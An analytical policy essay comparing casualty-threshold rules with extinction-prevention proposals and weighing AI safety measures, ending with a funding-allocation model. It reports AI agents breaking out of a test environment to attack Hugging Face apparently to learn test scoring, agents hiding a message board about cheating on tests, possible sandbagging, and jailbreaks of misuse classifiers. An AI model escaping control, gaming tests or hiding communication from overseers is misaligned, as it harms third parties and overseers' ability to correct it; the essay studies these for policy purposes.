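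The simulation results are not strong enough to justify moving many people from work on biological or cyber risks to work on escalation. That would take evidence that models change what human decision-makers do. Someone who cares only about extinction has a further reason for caution, since the RAND researchers considered nuclear war unlikely to kill everyone. For that person, the case for working on escalation depends mostly on whether a war would leave the survivors less able to control AI.

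## Can preventing extinction be written into rules as casualty thresholds are?

A legislature can write "more than 50 deaths" into a law without deciding whether AI could kill everyone. Legislators who put the chance of extinction at 0.4 percent and at 10 percent can both vote for it. Courts are also used to applying numbers. After a disaster, a judge can determine how many people died far more easily than whether humanity has lost most of its long-term potential.

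Legislators can also use smaller disasters to judge whether a law works. If such disasters become rarer after the law takes effect, it may be working, and if they become more common, legislators can tighten it. They couldn't adjust a rule against extinction this way, because an extinction would leave no one to revise it.

The feedback would be very slow, though. The median expert on the 2026 forecasting panel gave a 62 percent chance to an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. That is about 4 percent a year, or one event every 25 years. A law that halved this rate would raise the chance of a decade without such an event from 67 to 82 percent, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the law worked. Legislators need more frequent events to learn from, and most of those will be too small to cross the threshold.

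### From a death count to a laboratory test

Before a disaster there are no deaths to count, so evaluators have to measure something else. Getting from a death count to a test takes several steps. Here is how a company might do it for a biological attack, with invented numbers:

1. The harm threshold is an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.
2. The risk threshold is that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of such an attack by more than one in 10,000.
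3. To get a capability threshold, the company estimates that 20 groups a year will seriously attempt an attack, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of success without the model. The model may then add one in 200,000 to each group's chance, which makes success 1.5 times as likely.
4. For the test, volunteers try related laboratory tasks with and without the model, and evaluators compare the results.

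The result depends heavily on the number of groups, which is a guess. If only two groups a year make a serious attempt, the model could make success six times as likely without breaking the same risk threshold. To choose between a limit of 1.5 and a limit of 6, the company would need to know how many terrorist groups make serious attempts, and it has no good way to find out.

The test also leaves room for judgment. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 was too wide to tell whether the true figure was above or below the limit of 1.5. The limit also applies to a whole attack, not to one task. If an attack required five such tasks in a row, and a model made success at each 1.4 times as likely, the whole attack would be 5.4 times as likely to succeed.

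Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung sensibly advise relying mainly on capability thresholds, but the guesses in step 3 remain. A court could decide whether a model had exceeded the limit of 1.5, but it would have little basis for deciding whether 1.5 was the right limit. The exact death count in step 1 therefore makes the rule seem more exact than it is.

### How do aviation and nuclear power check their limits?

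The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours came from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per ten million hours for all systems combined. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them.

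Checking this by flying one aircraft for a billion hours would take 114,000 years, so engineers measure how often the parts fail and combine the results. If an aircraft needs only one of its three hydraulic systems, and each fails independently once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one event can disable all three systems. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three, and 112 people died.

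Nuclear regulators also use a proxy for deaths. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for damage to a reactor's core no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. The accident record provides a rough check on calculated risks of this kind. Five power reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. This is a reason to be wary of calculated risks even in a mature industry, though it doesn't show that American plants miss their target, because four of the five reactors were outside American jurisdiction.

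A government could write a limit on extinction risk in the same form. The British nuclear regulator considers a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death broadly acceptable. The same yearly risk of extinction would mean 8,200 expected deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion.

Compliance with a numerical limit on extinction risk would be hard to show. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has failure rates for the steps between a misbehaving AI system and human extinction, so the outcome would depend on whose forecast the law adopted. Combining the 2022 and 2026 forecasts gave a rough superforecaster estimate of a 0.4 percent chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over 74 years, that is about 54 in a million a year, and a regulator who relied on it would have to stop frontier development. A developer who considered the risk negligible would claim to be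 within the limit already.

### Would a casualty threshold have caught the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI's models had to break out of an isolated test environment to reach Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI afterwards paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported.

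No mass casualties were reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the breach did little tangible damage. He added that more capable systems behaving the same way could do far more, for example by building lasting networks of hijacked computers (NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*).

A rule that counts deaths after the event would not have covered the breach, even if the threshold were lowered from 50 deaths to one. A capability threshold derived from a death count would probably have failed to cover it too, because OpenAI had underestimated the model, and changing the casualty figure would not have corrected that.

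Nuclear regulators track faults that caused no harm but could have. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how likely each significant fault at an American plant was to end in core damage, and records it as a "precursor" if the chance was at least one in a million. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. Nobody was hurt, but the commission put the chance of core damage at about six in 1,000.

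An AI regulator could estimate how likely the Hugging Face breach would have been to kill 50 people if the agents had reached a hospital or a power grid. But the regulator would be guessing, because it lacks detailed models like those the commission has for each plant. A more practical rule would apply to the event itself, such as a model gaining access to an outside system without permission. People who disagree about extinction could support that rule as easily as a casualty threshold, and a court could apply it without counting casualties.

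Such events also happen often enough to learn from. MeriTalk lists the OpenAI breach, three incidents at Anthropic and one at Meta. If all five happened in one year, that is over 100 times the yearly rate that the experts' forecast implies for events with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

The drawback is that a named event can be minor. Meta attributed its incident to a mistake in setting up a test. A law that halted a company's training after every mistake of this kind would give staff a reason not to look for them. A law would keep most of the benefit by requiring a report and an outside investigation for each event, and a halt only if the developer can't show that it has regained control.

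### What do proposals against extinction limit?

The main proposals for preventing extinction limit how capable AI systems may become, how much computation developers may use, or how fast one model may help build the next. These limits don't use a death count.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for an international system that could halt AI development. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI published proposals within hours of each other.

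| Proposal | Trigger | Measure | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | enough political will to stop | worldwide halt to frontier AI | governments, under international agreements |
| Sanders-Casar bill | AI that exceeds human abilities or could destroy or disempower humanity | permanent ban, and a pause on other advanced AI until rules exist | a new federal department |
| Amodei's waiting period | completion of a much more capable model | 60 to 90 days before it may help improve later models | a qualified agency, which could extend the wait |
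| OpenAI's limits | a model about to pass an agreed level of capability | proof of adequate safeguards first | not specified |

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They want it built now, even if most people don't yet see a need to use it. If governments used it, the resulting "Halt" would last until the field had "justified confidence" that work could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades.

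Computation is the main thing governments could control. Frontier training requires many thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that limits on computation go out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after three years developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computation used to run it, and they would rather regulate large developers as companies.

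The most common objection to a halt is that rivals would not stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. This objection is strong against a pause by one country but weaker against a halt that includes China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. They also rate the risk of locking in bad values or a permanent tyranny as medium under their own plan. Anyone seeking that kind of power would certainly want to control a body able to stop AI everywhere.

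The superintelligence ban in the Sanders-Casar bill comes closest to a casualty threshold set at the death of all humans. It would cover any system with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Orlando Advocate's copy of the sponsors' press release. A company that broke the ban could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

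No evaluator could safely test whether a system can destroy humanity, so the new department would have to test for narrower abilities. The press release mentions several, including getting around shutdown commands, developing biochemical weapons and developing new AI in place of people. Each would need its own capability threshold, and the department would face the same guesswork as the company in the biological example.

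The other part of the definition is also hard to apply. The press release describes AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains". A summary of the bill quoted by MeriTalk covers systems that match or exceed it across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that wrote, translated and programmed as well as a typical professional but could not run a business might fall under the summary's definition but not the press release's. Developers would need to know which definition applied, because they could face 20 years in prison.

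The more immediate objection is political. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow the United States and let China catch up. In response, the sponsors propose seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

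Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, his proposal would bar a developer from using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). He compares this waiting period to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

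A 60-day wait would normally delay the new model's successor by less than 60 days, because the company could keep working with its older model in the meantime. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the successor by *w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days, provided the work would take longer than *w* days with the older model alone. The table assumes that the older model would need 180 days.

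| Speed of research with the new model | Days to the next model, no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 90 | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| 10 times as fast | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

The wait has little effect while AI is only a useful assistant and a much larger one once AI does most of the research, when people would most need time to check its work. This is an advantage over a fixed limit on computation. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the gain to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

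Anthropic has adopted the wait in the 14-day column for itself as an experiment. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's September call for a slowdown to cutting a car's speed from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks a cut to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. On the table's assumptions, a 14-day wait would add six to eleven weeks over those generations, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would add six to sixteen months. His criticism is right about Anthropic's experiment but applies much less to the proposed law.

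The longer wait could let Chinese developers catch up, a risk the shorter one mostly avoids. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so waiting six generations could use up the whole lead if Chinese developers did not wait too. He therefore pairs the proposal with stricter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centers.

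Amodei would also let regulators block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limits on computation, but he gives no values for the thresholds and leaves an agency to set them. thezvi worries that companies could game risk reports and that testing and auditing may lack enforcement. Even an agency with good thresholds would depend on companies for honest evidence.

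OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each level, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue that people could lose control of even a system with the right goals if its abilities far exceeded what they can understand (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)).

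The limits would rely partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. In general, for *N* tokens whose correct values the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

A lower figure means better prediction. Developers can measure it cheaply, and it tends to improve as models become more capable.

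Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in 64. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 64. If the other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, though the two predictions are equally good. Regulators could fix this by measuring per character on the same text. Pachocki also notes a problem that would be harder to fix. Perplexity misses the gains from letting a model reason step by step, so a model could go from harmless to dangerous without its perplexity changing.

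InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal offers a way to measure a limit, but so far nobody has set that limit or been named to enforce it.

### Can people test a rule if they can't test the disaster?

The strongest reason for limiting capabilities in advance is that nobody could learn from extinction, so a rule against it has to work the first time. Such limits will sometimes delay models that would have been harmless.

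Critics can reply that rules can easily become arbitrary when nobody can measure their goal. If a regulator blocks a model and humanity survives, supporters will say the rule worked and opponents will say the danger never existed. Neither can prove the other wrong, and an official who wanted to hurt a particular company could use the same uncertainty to justify blocking its model.

The charge of arbitrariness is the weaker part of this reply. Aviation's limit rests partly on a round guess that an aircraft has 100 ways to fail, and California's figure of 50 people seems to have come from bargaining. A rough number can still work well if people revise it as they learn from experience. A rule that can't be proved wrong is a more serious problem, because people have no reason to revise it.

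Rules can avoid much of that problem by depending on narrower, testable claims. OpenAI wants its first limit to focus on whether people can monitor a model, because it finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Researchers could check this by training models of increasing capability to misbehave in known ways and measuring how often the monitors catch them. The case for a limit on those grounds would be weak if the monitors caught 95 percent of cases at every level, and much stronger if that figure fell to 60 percent as capability increased.

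A waiting period can also be tested. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, and that the company says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That total doesn't show how serious the problems were. If companies had to report serious flaws by the day they found them, an agency could check whether they found anything important between days 60 and 90 of a wait, and shorten or extend the wait accordingly.

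Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended companies' early safety commitments on similar grounds. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, so he thought companies should adopt rough commitments and improve them quickly. He suggested that critics look less at whether a commitment is rigorous and more at how often the company revises it. Frequent revision suits company policies better than statutes, which legislatures seldom revisit, but it also lets companies weaken commitments that become expensive. A law could keep the duty fixed and have an agency review the capability thresholds every six months and publish its reasons for each change.

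The permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill is the hardest of the four proposals to test, because only a new act of Congress could lift it, however strong the evidence of safety. That is an advantage for someone who thinks people could never control a superintelligence. Anyone less certain should prefer a ban that ends when developers meet stated conditions, as long as those conditions are specific enough that a developer could fail to meet them.

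## Which safety measures reduce both mass casualties and extinction risk?

Many safety measures are worth having whether the aim is to prevent mass casualties or extinction, though a ban on superintelligence appeals mainly to people who fear extinction. For example, a company might secure its servers to keep a model away from terrorists or to stop the model from copying itself elsewhere, and much of the work would be the same. Eight such measures come up often, and they differ in how much they help with each aim and in how good the evidence for them is.

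### Securing model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could also remove the model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely. Preventing theft keeps the most capable models away from people who want help with a weapon. It also lowers the risk of extinction or disempowerment, because nobody can shut down a dangerous model if unknown copies are running elsewhere. A developer that loses its lead to theft may also cut safety work to regain it.

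Securing model weights could also support treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that countries could monitor how a model is used if its weights stay in a few known data centers, which requires security that other countries can check.

Security specialists use five levels of security from a 2024 RAND report. That report identified 38 distinct attack methods, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops organized criminals and insiders, and level 5 could plausibly stop the most capable states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3. Anthropic's standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminals, insiders and untargeted state hacking, but leaves determined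 state attackers to a later, higher standard.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted requirements for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would sit in sealed enclaves on a network with no outside connection, and a physical limit would cap how fast data could leave. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours at one gigabit a second, but would need about five years at 100 kilobits a second.

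That cap works the same way whether the thief is a spy or the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues say that defenses against the two overlap substantially, though their draft includes no defenses designed specifically for a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developers'. They aim to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029, because secure buildings and chips take years to prepare.

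There is little evidence that current security works. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, but a spy who stole weights would have no reason to announce it. RAND notes that research ideas leak more easily than weights, for example through a conversation or a visible screen. Weight security is also irrelevant to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

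### Safeguards against weapons misuse

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons. They also add classifiers, separate filters that look for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's improved design. A filter that uses little computing power checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a filter that uses more, which reads the answer together with the question. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged about 500 exchanges per million, compared with 3,800 refusals per million for an earlier design. Fewer mistaken refusals make it easier for a company to keep such filters switched on.

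Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's new system. None found a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets around the safeguards) that could extract fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and experts outside its reward program had already found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a more independent check. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. But the time an expert needed to find one that allowed biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two systems released six months apart. AISI argues that such delays create an "adaptation buffer", which gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

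Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used the weakest models, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help. In another case, a reseller sent other developers' models the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the reseller's operator, who was back within days.

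The first case shows that filters can reduce the help a determined user gets from one company, but the second shows that other companies' weaker filters can undo much of that benefit. In two further cases, Anthropic's classifier did little to hinder work on new toxins, because the company had designed it for known weapons with catastrophic potential. Since the same research can lead to a painkiller or a poison, Anthropic now favors giving advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

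These safeguards block one path to extinction, in which a person uses AI to create an extraordinarily lethal pathogen. They do almost nothing about a model that pursues its own aims. Users can also remove them from open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. The same article gives a reason not to ban these models outright: Hugging Face used them to investigate the July break-in after closed models misclassified its defensive work as an attack.

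### Screening DNA orders and stopping outbreaks

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This works even if the customer got instructions from an open-weight model, because they still need the DNA to carry them out.

The biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 estimated that mandatory screening and model safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the epidemic risk that AI adds, but they did not say how much each would contribute.

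The screening of synthetic DNA orders has serious gaps. In a test published in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to researchers who had disguised their orders. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned toxins could get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Updates can evidently improve screening, but it helps only if suppliers use it and keep it current.

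An AI system that wanted to release a pathogen would also need DNA, so screening DNA orders could make one path to extinction harder. The protection is partial because a much more capable system would be better at finding suppliers that don't screen.

If prevention fails, early detection and a fast response can still save most people. Public health agencies can test wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccine factories. If cases double every week, detecting an outbreak four weeks earlier means responding when there are one-sixteenth as many cases. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year, which is stronger evidence of lives saved than there is for any of the other measures.

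These defenses also make extinction less likely by keeping people alive and institutions working. Vaccines would help less if an attacker released several new pathogens at once. Good masks and air filtration work before anyone has identified the pathogen, so they are a better investment for someone worried about the worst cases.

Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) and OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) both call for government-wide work on resilience. This proposal is easy for AI companies to support because taxpayers would probably bear much of the cost.

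### Testing models before release

Independent evaluators check whether a model can help with weapons, attack computer networks or escape control. AISI, for example, tests skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 percent, though AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled test. The results matter for preventing both mass casualties and extinction, because an escaped model could attack a hospital or become impossible to shut down.

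Tests can give useful warnings, but only if someone acts on them. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already suggested frontier models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI had still underestimated the model involved.

Evaluators can also miss abilities that appear only when systems are used together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent and a specialized biology program may together be able to do things that testing each one alone would not reveal. A model might also perform badly to hide what it can do.

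Testing just before release is too late for some dangers. The agents that reached Hugging Face escaped during OpenAI's internal tests, when the public had no access to them. Evaluators would need to begin before employees use a model widely and have good access. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, got six days with limited records after the break-in, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company's own network, but the two groups did not evaluate that attack because their data did not cover the period when it happened.

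### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting lets other developers look for the same fault before it causes a larger disaster. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Soon afterwards, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had reached external networks during tests. The timing suggests that publicity about the first incident prompted them to look for similar failures.

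Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. CBS News reports that in May, OpenAI agents started a message board on an obscure German wiki and exchanged roughly 18,000 messages there, some about cheating on tests. Outside researchers found the message board only after the Hugging Face attack. If someone had recognized the problem in May, OpenAI would have had about two months' warning.

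Late reports also lose much of their value. In *What Also Happened*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it had notified dozens of third parties, and criticizes the company for disclosing incidents slowly. OpenAI was still sorting through a large number of cases, so some delay was understandable. A law could require companies to send a brief first notice within days, so that others are warned early, and to complete a full investigation later.

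### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. It is the most direct defense against a model that deceives people or seizes control. It also helps prevent mass casualties that a model would otherwise cause without being asked to. It offers less protection against human attackers, because a model that follows every instruction would also help a terrorist. Developers therefore also have to teach models when to refuse.

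In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had cut covert misbehavior by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 percent of test cases. But the trained model also identified tests as tests more often, which may explain part of the improvement. The 2026 break-ins suggest that such results do not yet carry over reliably to long tasks with many agents. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told CBS News that the world does not currently know how to build these systems safely.

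### Crisis communication between states

A direct line between governments can stop an accident or a false alarm from starting a war. During the Six-Day War in 1967, the United States used its hotline with the Soviet Union to explain why American warships were moving in the Mediterranean. This shows that leaders will use such a line in a crisis, though we can't know whether a larger war would have followed without it.

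The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could also fail if one side doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense ministry declined a call from the American defense secretary.

Avoiding a nuclear war could save hundreds of millions of lives. It would reduce extinction risk mostly indirectly, by preserving the institutions and cooperation people would need to control AI.

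### How the measures compare

The ratings below are judgments of how much each measure could achieve if governments and companies carried it out well.

| Measure | Mass casualties | Extinction or disempowerment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | partial | strong | keeps the most capable models under control, but attackers can use open-weight models |
| Misuse safeguards | partial | weak | delay human attackers, but don't address a model's own aims |
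| DNA screening | strong | partial | controls a material that biological attackers need, but a capable system may get around it |
| Pandemic detection and response | strong | partial | saves lives whatever caused the outbreak, but could be overwhelmed |
| Independent testing | partial | partial | reveals dangerous abilities, if evaluators have access and someone acts |
| Incident reporting | partial | partial | lets others fix a fault, but only after someone notices it |
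| Alignment research | partial | strong | addresses a model's own aims, but not every human attacker |
| Crisis communication | partial | weak | helps with accidents and false alarms, but mainly affects one route to catastrophe |

### Why do so many measures help with both?

Paths to extinction often begin with the same abilities and mistakes as smaller disasters. A model that can hack into a hospital's computers may also be able to escape from its developer's computers. A company that misjudges what its model can do may give too much freedom both to criminals who use the model and to the model itself.

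In their 2023 overview of AI risks, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe how competition could lead a company to spend less on information security, and how a model could then leak to someone with malicious intent. They conclude that people trying to prevent existential catastrophe should also address smaller harms, because ignoring them can make dangerous practices seem normal.

Their argument is convincing where someone can identify the connection. Better security at that company would interrupt the whole sequence. But almost any social problem could contribute to an existential catastrophe in some way. To justify making one a priority, someone has to show that the connection is strong and that money spent on the problem would do more than money spent directly on alignment or security.

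### Where does the overlap end?

A safeguard built to stop one person may not stop a much more capable system. In an earlier test of one of Anthropic's filters, testers found only one universal jailbreak, and it took 100 hours. A lone attacker might give up well before then. If 1,200 AI agents could divide the work evenly, they would put in 100 hours in five minutes. Some of the work probably can't be divided, but working in parallel could still greatly shorten the delay.

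AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attacks. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort a company put into them.

Success at stopping known misuse is also weak evidence of how a model will behave without a malicious user. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. Even a filter that caught every request for help with a biological weapon would not have stopped the attack, because it involved no such request.

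OpenAI treats misuse and loss of control as separate problems in its policy proposals. The proposals include defenses against AI-enabled biological threats, and international standards for preserving human control and for deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

### How could a funder divide the money?

Suppose a funder has $100 million and thinks the two aims are equally likely to be the right target. It considers four of the measures, gives 3 points for "strong", 2 for "partial" and 1 for "weak", and averages each measure's scores for the two aims. For example, pandemic defense gets 2.5 and crisis communication gets 1.5.

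Giving everything to the highest score would ignore diminishing returns. Suppose instead that quadrupling the money for a measure doubles its benefit. The best budget then gives each measure a share in proportion to the square of its score:

share = score² / the sum of all the squared scores

| Measure | If only mass casualties count | If both aims count equally | If only extinction and disempowerment count |
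|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic detection and response | $43m | $33m | $22m |
| Alignment research | $19m | $33m | $50m |
| Independent testing | $19m | $21m | $22m |
| Crisis communication | $19m | $12m | $6m |

The mixed budget in the middle achieves about 98 percent of the best possible benefit for either aim. A funder that budgets entirely for the wrong aim still achieves about 93 percent, because all four measures help with both.

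That result depends on the scores being close together. If "strong" were worth 10 points, "partial" 3 and "weak" 1, choosing the wrong aim would achieve about 59 percent of the possible benefit, while a mixed budget would achieve about 89 percent. A funder therefore has more reason to spread its money when the measures are more specialized.

The example also treats points for reducing mass casualties as equal to points for reducing extinction risk. A funder that gives great weight to future generations would count the extinction points more heavily and move towards the right-hand column.

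How a funder should divide its money also depends on what others have spent. If someone else had already put $30 million into alignment research, the funder using the middle column should contribute about $13 million to it instead of $33 million. It would add the $20 million difference to its spending on the other three measures, with half going to pandemic defense.
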